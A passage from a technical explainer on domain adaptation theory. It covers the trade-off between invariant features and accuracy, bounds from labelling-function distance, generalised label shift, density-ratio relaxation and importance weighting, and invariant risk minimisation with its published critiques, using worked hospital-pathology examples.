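where H is entropy in bits and Δ is the gap in class proportions. With equal numbers of patches from A and B, H(D) is 1 bit, and 70% of all patches are tumour, so H(Y) is 0.881 bits. Invariant features can keep 0.481 bits. The missing 0.4 bits correspond to the 400 patches per hospital in the counting argument: at those feature values A's patches are healthy and B's are tumours, so the features leave the label as uncertain as a coin toss.

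At the other extreme, features that keep all the label information must contain at least I(D; Y) bits of information about the domain. Here I(D; Y) is 0.147 bits, which equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions.

Using one representation for a random share of patches and a second for the rest gives any combination on the straight line between the two extremes. This leads to a test. A representation is certainly not optimal if

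I(D; Z) / I(D; Y) + H(Y | Z) / (Δ · H(D)) > 1.

A representation that contains 0.1 bits of information about the hospital and leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the label scores 0.68 + 0.75 = 1.43, so a better representation exists. A score below 1 does not show whether a better one exists, because the best achievable combinations may lie beyond the line.

They applied the test to the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from US census records whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, and the "domain" is gender. All four representations they tried were suboptimal. Adversarial training reduced the information about gender from 0.092 to 0.068 bits and the information about income from 0.216 to 0.202 bits. Income alone reveals only 0.037 bits about gender, so a perfect income predictor would have contained more information about income and less about gender. But much of the gap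 is probably due to the fact that census records don't determine income, more than to any failure of the training methods.

The result also applies to domain generalisation, where D indicates which labelled training domain an example came from. Invariant features then raise the average cross-entropy loss across the training domains by at least Δ · H(D). This increase is easier to notice than in domain adaptation, because all the domains have labels. The minimum increase is smaller when one domain contributes few examples, since a classifier can achieve invariance by making most of its mistakes there. If B supplied 10% of the patches, the minimum would fall from 0.4 to 0.19 bits.

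For regression, they derive a limit for the whole range between the extremes. Suppose a model predicts tumour diameters, which average 10 mm at A and 14 mm at B, with a standard deviation of 4 mm at each. With equal numbers from each hospital, the difference in averages accounts for 20% of the total variance, and invariant features must lose that 20%. If the features may explain a share α of the variance in D, the share of the label variance they can keep is at most

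(ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²,

where ρ is the correlation between the label and the domain, and ρ² is 0.2 here. The limit rises from 80% at α = 0 to 87% at α = 0.01 and 94% at α = 0.05. The last small amount of invariance is therefore the most expensive. The limit is exact for Gaussian features. With only two domains, it may not be fully attainable.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult data shows how actual errors compare with the minimum. They trained one network without a domain head and others with a domain head given increasing weight. The last column below is the 0.197 gap in the true shares of high earners minus the gap in predictions.

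| Weight on domain loss | Sum of errors | Gap in positive predictions | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight to 5 nearly closed the gap in predictions and increased the errors by only 0.02, because the network's ordinary mistakes already exceeded the bound's minimum. Raising it further to 50 closed hardly any more of the gap but added another 0.065 to the errors, which the bound doesn't explain.

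### Later work on the trade-off

Invariance can raise the source loss even when class proportions match. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) shows that if features must have the same joint distribution with the label in every domain, the best achievable source loss rises by at least an "information gap", the information about the label that invariance discards. In the stain table, dropping colour hurt performance on the source in this way but lowered the target error.

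Research on concept erasure studies how much other information remains when a concept D, such as gender, is removed from a model's features without a particular task in mind. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), the features can keep at most H(X | D) bits about the input X. If D is which of two equally common hospitals an image came from, this limit is at most one bit below H(X), however detailed the images are. One bit is very little of the information in an image, but removing it can eliminate nearly half of the label information, as the calculation above shows. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) traces the trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping other information in language models, protecting the concept from both linear and nonlinear classifiers. It finds a better trade-off in more capable models, whose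 features separate concepts more cleanly.

Other work requires features to be invariant conditional on the label. Exact invariance of P(Z) rules out the correct label as a feature, because the label's distribution differs between A and B. Within each class, though, the label is identical at both hospitals, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues recommend matching P(Z | Y) instead of P(Z). *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) proposes a similar approach to counting objects when their density differs between domains. It aligns features within groups defined by the label, and estimates the target's groups from predicted labels.

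Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studies the trade-off under this weaker requirement, which the fairness literature calls separation. Given the true label, the prediction must not depend on the group. A perfect classifier always satisfies this. For imperfect classifiers, Xu proves that randomising between at most two predictors is enough to get arbitrarily close to the best trade-off, and that each further step towards separation reduces utility by at least as much as the one before.

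Xu also shows that separation limits accuracy under label shift, where the inputs give no further information about the group once the label is known. In that case, a predictor that satisfies separation can do no better than one that ignores the group. In the earlier label-shift table, the rule "irregular means tumour" finds 70% of tumours at both hospitals and has an error of 12% at B. A rule that also uses the hospital can lower this error to 10% by labelling every patch at B healthy, but it then misses every tumour there.

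## Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Invariant features and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error without a further assumption about the labels. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions. For each, a developer can check some of the conditions with source labels and unlabelled target data, but has to assume that the rest hold.

### The distance between the labelling functions

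The best joint error λ* is hard to judge in advance, because it depends on the class H as well as on the domains. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a distance between the two domains' labelling functions. Let f_S(x) be the probability that input x has label 1 in the source, and f_T(x) the same probability in the target. Their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|),

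where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. The last term is the average change in P(Y | X), which also appeared in the total-variation bound. The divergence is the classical one, extended to functions that output probabilities. The bound also holds for features, with Z in place of X.

The proof starts with the target error of h, which is the average distance from h to f_T over the target. Averaging over the source instead changes this distance by at most ½ d_HΔH. On the source, the distance from h to f_T is at most the distance from h to f_S, which is the source error, plus the distance from f_S to f_T. Taking these steps in the opposite order gives the version with the distance from f_S to f_T averaged over the target.

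The table compares this bound with the classical one on the hospital data, where H contains every function of the listed features.

| Data and features | Rule | Actual ε_T | Classical bound | Labelling-function bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain table, colour and shape | Dark means tumour | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Stain table, shape only | Irregular means tumour | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Conditional-shift table, shape only | Irregular means tumour | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

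The new bound is exact in the last two rows, because it doesn't add the best rule's mistakes to those of the trained classifier.

The printed theorem allows any class H, but its proof requires H to contain f_S and f_T, since the divergence covers only pairs of functions in H. Suppose every patch at hospital A is regular and healthy, and every patch at hospital B is irregular and tumour. The labelling function "irregular means tumour" is correct at both hospitals, so the last term is 0. If H contains only the classifier "always healthy", the source error and the divergence are also 0. The printed bound on the target error is therefore 0, but the classifier is wrong on every patch at B. Adding the labelling function to H repairs the bound, because it never disagrees with the classifier at A and always disagrees with it at B, so half the divergence becomes 1.

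Another difficulty is that when the domains don't overlap, the source data don't determine the value of f_S on target inputs. In the interval example, Zhao and colleagues let f_S equal 1 for every input above −0.5, and f_T equal 1 for every input below 1.5. These functions disagree on half of each domain, so the last term is 0.5. But the rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is also correct in both domains, and using it for both functions makes the term zero.

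Zhao and colleagues cite this example as a case where their bound is tighter than the classical one. They take H to be the rules that label points 0 inside an interval and 1 outside it, and state that λ* is 1. However, the rule that assigns 0 between −1 and −0.5 makes no errors on the source and misclassifies only half the target. λ* is therefore 0.5, the same as their term.

A developer can estimate the source error and the divergence. If the class fits the source labels closely, it probably contains something close to f_S. The version of the bound averaged over the target requires only that f_S be in H, but the developer still has to believe that f_T is close to f_S. Under covariate shift this is true for raw inputs, but not necessarily for learned features. When the shift map aligns the two intervals, it removes the divergence but raises both the last term and λ* to 1.

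### An exact split of the target loss

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, derive an equality in place of a bound. It applies to cross-entropy loss and to the best possible source predictor, which outputs P_S(Y | z) for each feature value z:

target loss = source loss + representation shift + conditional label divergence.

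The representation shift is the change in loss if P(Z) changes to the target's but P(Y | Z) stays as it was in the source. In symbols, it is E_T[H_S(Y | z)] − E_S[H_S(Y | z)], where H_S(Y | z) is the entropy of the source label at z. The conditional label divergence is the further change when P(Y | Z) also becomes the target's. It equals

E_T[KL(P_T(Y | z) ‖ P_S(Y | z)) + H_T(Y | z) − H_S(Y | z)].

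For the three kinds of shift in the hospital tables, with nuclear shape as the feature and natural logarithms, the terms are as follows.

| Hospital B | Source loss | Representation shift | Conditional label divergence | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.488 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.533 |
| Label shift | 0.488 | 0.045 | −0.062 | 0.471 |
| Conditional shift | 0.488 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.780 |

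The developer can compute the source loss and the representation shift, and neither differs between the first two rows. Computing the remaining term requires target labels. Despite its name, this term can be negative. It is negative under label shift, where most of B's patches are regular ones whose labels are more predictable than they were at A.

DANN reduces the representation shift but ignores the conditional label divergence. Wu and colleagues also show that the representation shift is at most the total variation between the feature distributions times the largest value of H_S(Y | z). If every feature value has only one possible label in the source, this maximum is zero, so changing how common each value is does not increase the shift, and exact invariance is stricter than necessary.

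They use the equality to explain why DANN adapts successfully from MNIST to MNIST-M. Their illustration keeps the source from the square example but places every target point on the line x₁ = 0. A representation that keeps x₁ no longer aligns the domains, so alignment requires using x₂, the correct coordinate. Similarly, they argue, the digit's shape is the only predictive signal that both datasets contain, so aligning the features also aligns the labels.

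This explanation assumes that g can only select signals. A more flexible g could keep x₂ and reverse its sign for target points, which would align the features just as well but get every target label wrong. The fully connected network described earlier placed many MNIST-M digits among source digits of other classes, so the labels do not align automatically, even on this pair.

The equality also requires the two domains to have features with the same support. Wu and colleagues say this is essentially no restriction, because mixing a tiny amount of Gaussian noise into each domain achieves it. But wherever the source has no real data, the noise would then determine P_S(Y | z), and a developer would have almost no examples to learn it from.

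### Matching features within each class

Tachet des Combes and colleagues assume that features have the same distribution in both domains within each class. They call this generalised label shift:

P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y) for every class y.

Ordinary label shift is the same assumption applied to raw inputs. Applying it to the features instead allows tumours to look different at the two hospitals, as long as g removes the difference. A g that outputs the correct label satisfies this condition, so the lower bound for invariant features does not apply. A constant g also satisfies it, so the guarantee requires low source error too.

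Under this assumption, a classifier has the same error rate within each class at both hospitals. In the label-shift table, the rule misclassifies 30% of tumour patches and 10% of healthy ones. Its error must therefore lie between 10% and 30% for any mix of the two, as it did at B (12%). The theorem in the paper states that

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 × (largest error rate within any class).

The developer can measure the right-hand side with source labels alone. If the assumption holds only approximately, the paper bounds the gap between the two errors by

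|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ ‖P_S(Y) − P_T(Y)‖₁ × (largest class error) + 2(k − 1)Δ,

where k is the number of classes and ‖·‖₁ adds up the changes in their proportions. Δ is the largest change between domains in how often the classifier mistakes one given class for another. Measuring Δ requires target labels.

To train such features, the developer first needs to know how the class proportions differ. Suppose half of A's patches are tumour, and the classifier finds 90% of the tumours there and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy patches. Its confusion matrix, as shares of all patches at A, is:

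| | Truly tumour | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted tumour | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Predicted healthy | 0.05 | 0.40 |

At B the same classifier labels 83% of the unlabelled patches tumour. Let w₁ be the ratio of B's tumour share to A's, and w₀ the same ratio for healthy tissue. If the assumption holds, then

0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₀ = 0.83
0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₀ = 0.17

The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, so 90% of B's patches are tumour. In matrix form, w = C⁻¹μ, where C is the confusion matrix and μ lists the share of B's patches predicted to be in each class.

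Weighted alignment then counts each tumour patch from A 1.8 times in the domain loss and each healthy patch 0.2 times. A's 500 tumour and 500 healthy patches now count as 900 and 100, the mix at B, so matching the features no longer forces any errors. The label loss uses separate weights so that every class counts equally, because the guarantee depends on the worst class.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the classifier is poor. With the classifier above, an error of one percentage point in the 83% changes the estimated tumour share by 1.4 points. If the classifier found only 55% of tumours and flagged 45% of healthy patches, the same error would change the estimate by ten points. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore look for the weights that come closest to solving the equations, rather than inverting the matrix. The weights must be non-negative and give class shares that add up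 to 1. They repeat this after each pass through the data and average the result with the previous weights.

The procedure is also circular. The equations give the true weights only if the features already match within each class, but the developer needs the weights to train such features. Suppose ordinary DANN has already aligned the two hospitals perfectly with no source errors. The classifier then labels half of B's patches tumour, the equations give w₁ = w₀ = 1, and training continues as before with a target error of at least 0.4. The paper proves more generally that once the source error is zero and the target features match the source features under some set of weights, the procedure returns those weights, whether or not they are correct.

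Even correct weights do not ensure that the classes match. In the interval example both domains are balanced, so the correct weights are 1, and the shift map passes every check while swapping the classes. Unequal class proportions rule out some of these failures. If 90% of B's patches are tumour, and an aligned classifier with no source errors labels 90% of all B's patches as tumour, it mislabels at most 20%. This limit is twice the share of the smaller class, so when the classes are balanced it is 100% and excludes nothing.

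A further theorem shows that weighted alignment implies generalised label shift if the feature space can be divided into one region per class, with each class staying in its own region in both domains. That condition already guarantees a perfect classifier for the target. The developer can confirm the condition for the source but has to assume it for the target.

### Limiting the density ratio

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, avoid estimating class weights. They don't require the two feature densities to be equal, only that the target density is never more than 1 + β times the source density:

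P_T(z) / P_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z.

Every feature value in the target then also occurs in the source, but the source may contain values that are rare or absent in the target. Setting β to zero gives exact alignment.

Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs, with 50% cats in the source and 75% in the target. If the classifier makes no source errors, the earlier counting argument shows that at least 25% of its target predictions are wrong under exact alignment. A perfect classifier requires a target-to-source ratio of 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 for cats and 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 for dogs. The condition allows these ratios when β is at least 0.5.

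Relaxing the condition also allows worse outcomes. With no source errors, the range of possible target errors is:

| β | Share of target labelled cat | Lowest possible ε_T | Highest possible ε_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 40–60% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 25–75% | 0 | 1 |

In the worst case for β = 0.5, all target cats get the features of source dogs and all target dogs get the features of source cats. The ratios are again 1.5 and 0.5, so the condition still holds even though the classifier is always wrong on the target. A larger β therefore makes a good solution possible without making it more likely. It also magnifies source mistakes, because a feature region where the classifier errs can be up to 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source.

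One way to train with this condition is to change the domain head. With β = 0.5, the head's target probability is kept at or above 0.6 for every example. Under the perfect matching, cats have a target probability of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.50) = 0.6, and dogs would have 0.33, which the limit raises to 0.6. The head then outputs 0.6 for every animal, so it no longer pushes the extractor to change the features.

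Another method keeps only the source examples that look most like the target. With β = 0.5, it keeps two-thirds of each batch, so a batch of 30 source cats and 30 source dogs is cut to 40 examples. If the domain head ranks the features well, those will be 30 cats and 10 dogs, the same mix as the target. Wu and colleagues note that this sorting lacks a theoretical justification for small batches, though it worked well for them.

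One way to exclude the swapped solution is to assume that target examples connect to source examples. Suppose the source contains small and medium-sized animals, and the target medium-sized and large ones. A large cat then connects to a medium-sized cat through a series of cats, each slightly smaller than the last. If the feature map g is continuous, the features also change gradually along the series. If alignment has also left the gap between the cat and dog regions empty, the features can't cross from one region to the other.

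The theorem makes this precise with several quantities:

- L is the most that g can stretch the distance between two inputs.
- Δ is the gap between the two classes' source features, after leaving out a share δ₂ of the source.
- δ₁ is the share of the target where the density ratio may exceed 1 + β.
- δ₃ is the share of the target that has no suitable chain to the source.

A suitable chain consists of target inputs with the same label, ends at an input that also occurs in the source, and has steps shorter than Δ/L. Each step then moves the features by less than Δ, too little to cross the gap. The chains also have to survive the removal of small parts of both domains. Under these conditions,

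ε_T ≤ (1 + β)ε_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

For example, with β = 0.5, ε_S = 0.02, δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.01 and δ₃ = 0.02, the limit is 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.11.

Everything except δ₃ depends only on the network, the source labels and the unlabelled inputs, although estimating a density ratio over hundreds of features is difficult in practice. The developer has to assume that δ₃ is small, because checking that a chain stays within one class requires target labels. The assumption also fails completely when no input could occur in both domains, as with black-and-white MNIST digits and their coloured MNIST-M versions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may work in such cases and leave them to future research.

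### Importance weighting and overlap

If the source covers the target and covariate shift holds, a developer doesn't need alignment at all. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source example by

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x),

and the weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the target loss. The earlier covariate-shift calculation used this method, with weights of 0.4 for irregular patches and 1.4 for regular ones.

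The weakness of the weighted estimate is its variance. Suppose half of B's patches contain fat, a classifier has a 20% error rate both on patches with fat and on patches without it, and A supplies 1,000 labelled patches. The precision of the estimate then depends on how many of A's patches contain fat.

| Share of A's patches with fat | Weight on each | Equivalent number of target patches | Standard error |
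|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 1% | 50 | 40 | 7.1 points |
| 0.1% | 500 | 4 | 22 points |

In the last row, a sample of 1,000 patches has a 37% chance of containing no fat, in which case the estimate ignores half of the target. If fat never occurs at A, its weight is undefined and the method does not apply.

Johansson and colleagues combine importance weighting with a penalty for target features that the source covers poorly. They choose a threshold τ. Where the source density is at least τ, they use the weight P_T(z)/P_S(z), and elsewhere they use a weight of 1. Their bound is

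ε_T ≤ weighted source error + support penalty + η.

The penalty counts only features that are rarer than τ in the source and at least as common in the target. It equals the share of target examples with these features minus the share of source examples with them. This assumes the worst case, in which the classifier is wrong on every extra target example with these features.

Suppose the classifier's error rate at A is 10% on regular patches and 20% on the other two kinds:

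| Kind of patch | Share at A | Share at B | Error rate at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Irregular | 39% | 30% | 20% |
| Fat | 1% | 20% | 20% |

With τ = 0.05, the weighted error is 0.050 + 0.060 + 0.002 = 0.112 and the penalty is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so the total is 0.302 before adding η. With τ = 0.005, the bound weights every patch and has no penalty, so the total falls to 0.15. But each fat patch then has a weight of 20, and about ten patches in a sample of 1,000 would determine the estimate for a fifth of the target. Lowering τ therefore makes the bound less pessimistic but its estimate noisier.

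If the two domains are identical, this bound equals the source error, whereas the classical bound can be three times as large. This bound also doesn't penalise harmless differences between domains. Johansson and colleagues compare a target that the source covers completely with one that it covers only partly. The maximum mean discrepancy is larger for the fully covered target, but their support penalty is 0 for that target and 0.33 for the partly covered one.

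When the domains don't overlap at all, the penalty is 1 and the bound is uninformative. A second version of the theorem replaces the worst case with an assumption that the loss belongs to a known family of functions, such as smooth ones. The penalty then becomes the largest difference between the domains in any such function's average over the poorly covered region. This bound can be informative even when the domains don't overlap, but the developer has to believe that the loss is that smooth where there are no labels.

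The last term, η, is the added loss from the information that g discards by merging inputs. Merging inputs can change P(Y | Z) even under the covariate shift that Johansson and colleagues assume. η equals the classifier's average loss over the target features with the target's labels, minus its average loss over the same features with the source's labels. For the coordinate x₁ in the square example, η is 1.

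When g is invertible, η is zero. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that η grows as g becomes less invertible, under suitable smoothness assumptions. They suggest training g so that another network can reconstruct the input from the features.

The stain table shows that the conjecture does not hold in general. Suppose covariate shift holds for the full images, and g keeps only colour and shape. Weighting A's patches to match B gives the rule "dark means tumour" an estimated error of 15.6%, but its actual error is 50%, so η is 0.344. If g also discards colour, it becomes less invertible, yet η falls to zero. Training the network to reconstruct its input would have favoured keeping colour.

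### Where each bound depends on target labels

In the interval example, the shift has a target error of 1 and the flip has a target error of 0, but a developer's measurements of the features are the same for both maps.

| Approach | Quantity that needs target labels | Value for the shift | Value for the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling-function bound | Distance between f_S and f_T on the features | 1 | 0 |
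| Generalised label shift | Change in class-by-class mistakes, Δ | 1 | 0 |
| Relaxed alignment | Share of the target without a chain, δ₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Support-based bound | Loss from discarded information, η | 1 | 0 |

In three of the rows, the unobservable quantity depends on g, so it can grow unnoticed during training, just as λ* can. A developer who relies on one of these bounds has to make an assumption about the particular network that training will produce.

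Relaxed alignment depends more on the data. Its chains connect inputs, not features, so a developer can consider before training whether the chains are likely to exist. The disadvantage is that δ₃ is 1 for both maps, because the two intervals don't touch. The bound therefore doesn't reflect that the flip is right everywhere.

Different kinds of knowledge about real hospitals support different assumptions. If tumours look alike at both hospitals after g removes the stain, and only their frequency differs, generalised label shift is plausible. If stain strength varies gradually and the two hospitals' ranges overlap, chains are plausible. A developer could search the unlabelled slides for such chains, but only a pathologist could confirm that the diagnosis stays the same along them.

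## Seeking one prediction rule across several training domains

The guarantees so far depend on P(Y | Z) being nearly the same in the target as in the source, which a developer with one labelled domain cannot check. A developer with labelled slides from several hospitals can check whether P(Y | Z) is the same at all of them, and may hope that features passing this check will keep the same relation to the label at a new hospital. Unlike matching P(Z), this allows feature values to occur at different rates across hospitals, as long as the label distribution for each value stays the same. The approach uses no target data, so researchers study it mainly for domain generalisation.

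### Stable causes and unstable cues

The reason to expect some features to predict the label in the same way across domains is causal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can do well by recognising the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the link between background and label varies between the two countries, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same.

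They make the idea precise with a regression problem. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

- X₁ is random with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

Two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best linear coefficients for predicting Y in each.

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
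| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule that predicts Y from its cause, X₁, is the same in both domains. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data relies mostly on X₂, because X₂ is a less noisy predictor of Y. If a faulty instrument in a third domain always records X₂ as 1,000, the first domain's rule for predicting Y from both inputs is wrong by about 900, while the rule Y = X₁ is unaffected.

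Matching P(Z) would be the wrong goal here, because it would reject X₁, whose variance differs between domains. P(Y | X₁) also differs, because the noise in Y varies. Only the average of Y given X₁ is constant, which is all Arjovsky and colleagues require. For yes-or-no labels, the average of Y given Z determines P(Y | Z), so requiring a constant average is the same as requiring a constant P(Y | Z).

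What counts as a cause is less clear when the input is an image. In a dialogue at the end of the paper, one character argues that human annotations are effects of the pixels, because the annotator looked at them. P(Y | X) should then be fairly stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of working. But if the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the tumour causes the image, and the relation between image and label is more likely to change between hospitals.

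### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Write L_e for the loss in domain e. The problem is to

minimise over g and h: the sum over e of L_e(h(g(X))),

subject to: in every domain e, no other classifier on the features g(X) has a lower loss than h.

The problem has two levels because testing a candidate g means solving a separate training problem in each domain. With cross-entropy or squared error, the average label at each feature value determines the best output there, so one classifier can be best in every domain only if those averages agree. Using the number of mistakes as the loss would be a much weaker test, because "green means cow" is the most accurate background rule in both countries, whether 80% or 90% of the cows are in pastures.

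Solving both levels exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. Let f(X) be the network's output and multiply it by a number w. If f is already the best output for domain e, a small change in w away from 1 can't reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to w is zero. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

the sum over e of [ L_e(f) + α (∂L_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ],

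where α is the weight on the penalty.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" also considers penalising the distance between h and the best classifier in each domain, but this penalty behaves badly when the network has nearly discarded a feature. If the features are X₁ and c·X₂, the best classifier compensates for a small c with a large coefficient, so the distance grows without limit as c shrinks, then drops to zero when c is exactly 0. Penalising the derivative of each domain's loss with respect to h avoids this jump.

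### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST digits coloured red or green. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but Arjovsky and colleagues flip it at random for 25% of the images. They then choose a colour that matches the label in 80% of the images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
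|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Predict from colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Matching P(Z) does not help with this problem. The labels are balanced, so half the images are red in every domain, and a feature extractor that keeps only colour produces perfectly invariant features. It also has a lower source error than one that keeps only shape. Matching P(Z | Y) would rule out colour, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, but it would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains.

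With labels −1 and +1 and the squared loss ½(f − Y)², the derivative in the penalty is the average of f² minus the average of f·Y. Suppose f is +c for red images and −c for green ones, and red is the more common colour for label +1. The derivative is zero at c = 0.6 in the first training domain and at c = 0.8 in the second, so no non-zero c makes it zero in both. If f is instead +c or −c depending on shape, c = 0.5 makes it zero in both.

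A compromise of c = 0.7 for colour gives losses of 0.325 and 0.185, or 0.51 in total, and a squared derivative of 0.0049 in each domain. The shape rule has a total loss of 0.75 and no penalty, so its objective is lower than the colour rule's only when α is above about 25.

| Training | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
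| Source-only, grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM removed most of the network's dependence on colour without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. However, the comparison with source-only training was biased in IRM's favour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM's settings in the original experiment were chosen using accuracy on the test domain as well as the training domains, while the source-only settings were chosen arbitrarily. They reran the experiment with the squared loss and random settings for both methods, and IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. But the IRM network that best met the IRM training objective did notably worse on the test domain than a constant output of 0. No principled way of choosing α is known. On the DomainBed benchmark, source-only training did about as well as the methods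 designed for new domains.

### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues then changed the rates so that shape disagrees with the label in 10% of images, while colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of images in the two training domains and 90% in the test domain. They reduced each image to two values, shape and colour, and assumed unlimited data and an unrestricted network, so the results depend only on the objective.

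| Predictor | Output size when shape and colour agree | Output size when they disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest loss with zero penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The shape-only predictor is the best one that satisfies the original two-level constraint. The penalty is zero both for it and for the predictor in the last row, which is chosen because its training loss is lower. That predictor depends on colour even more than the source-only predictor does.

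The penalty does not detect this because changing w rescales all the outputs together, so the penalty depends on only one number per domain. When shape and colour both indicate +1, the average label is 0.946 in the first training domain and 0.929 in the second. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The last predictor outputs 0.96 in the first case, which is too high in both domains, and 0.29 in the second case, which is too low in both. In each domain, the two errors cancel exactly in the derivative with respect to w.

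All three predictors in the table take their sign from shape, so each is wrong on 10% of the test images. The failure is misplaced confidence, which affects the loss but not the accuracy. With squared loss, it occurs only when shape disagrees with the label in less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of images, so it did not appear at the original rate of 25%. Adding training domains doesn't help if colour disagrees with the label in less than 28% of the images in each. The effect was milder in real networks trained on the coloured images. IRM and source-only training had similar test losses, though IRM did worse when the network processed colour and shape separately.

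Even if the two-level constraint is enforced exactly, IRM can choose poorly between invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains in which either of two features can support an invariant predictor. Each feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and in every domain the average label for a given value of either feature is 0.3 times that value. But the second feature is 0, and so uninformative, more often in some domains than in others. Its loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50, while the first feature's loss is always 0.47. If the second feature is informative in the training domains, IRM selects it, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

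Finite samples cause another problem. Even if the true rate at which shape disagrees with the label is 25% everywhere, the rates in three samples might be 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. No useful predictor then satisfies the constraint exactly. When the penalty weight α is small, the penalised version gives nearly the same predictor as it would on the true distributions, but above some value of α, it jumps to a predictor that always outputs 0.

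### How many training domains are enough

In the two-value version of the coloured digits, any two domains with different colour rates are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across all such domains. Kamath and colleagues extend this result to other families of domains with finitely many possible inputs and labels. If the probabilities in such a family are analytic functions of some parameters, almost any two of its domains have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. An analytic function's values over a small range determine it everywhere, as with a polynomial. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities could start to behave differently outside the range that the training domains cover.

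Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reach a much less favourable result for continuous features. In their model, each input mixes stable features, whose relation to the label is fixed across domains, with environmental features, whose relation to it varies. Given the label, both kinds are Gaussian, with means that change sign with the label. They assume that the developer has unlimited data from each training domain and that the mixing loses no information.

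Suppose the mixing is linear and there are d environmental features. With more than d training domains, and barring coincidences, every non-trivial linear solution to the IRM constraint uses none of the environmental features. With d or fewer domains whose environmental means are linearly independent, some solution uses environmental features and has a strictly lower training loss than the best predictor that doesn't, so minimizing the IRM objective favors that solution.

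An example with two hospitals and two environmental features, colour and brightness, shows why. All the noise has variance 1. At hospital A, colour averages +2 for tumours and −2 for healthy tissue, and brightness is unrelated to the label. At hospital B, the two features swap roles. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages ±2 with a variance of 2 at both hospitals, so the best classifier for the sum is the same at both. We can then add a stable feature that averages ±1, and a hospital C where colour averages −2 for tumours and +2 for healthy tissue, and brightness is unrelated to the label.

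| Features used | Accuracy at A and B | Accuracy at C |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84% | 84% |
| Colour plus brightness | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

All three rows satisfy the IRM constraint at A and B, and IRM selects the last. The second row illustrates another of their theorems. A solution that uses no stable features can still beat the best stable predictor in training if the environmental combination separates the classes more clearly than the stable features do and the classes are not too unbalanced. A third training hospital where colour and brightness both average ±2 would show that the sum is unstable, because the sum would average ±4 there.

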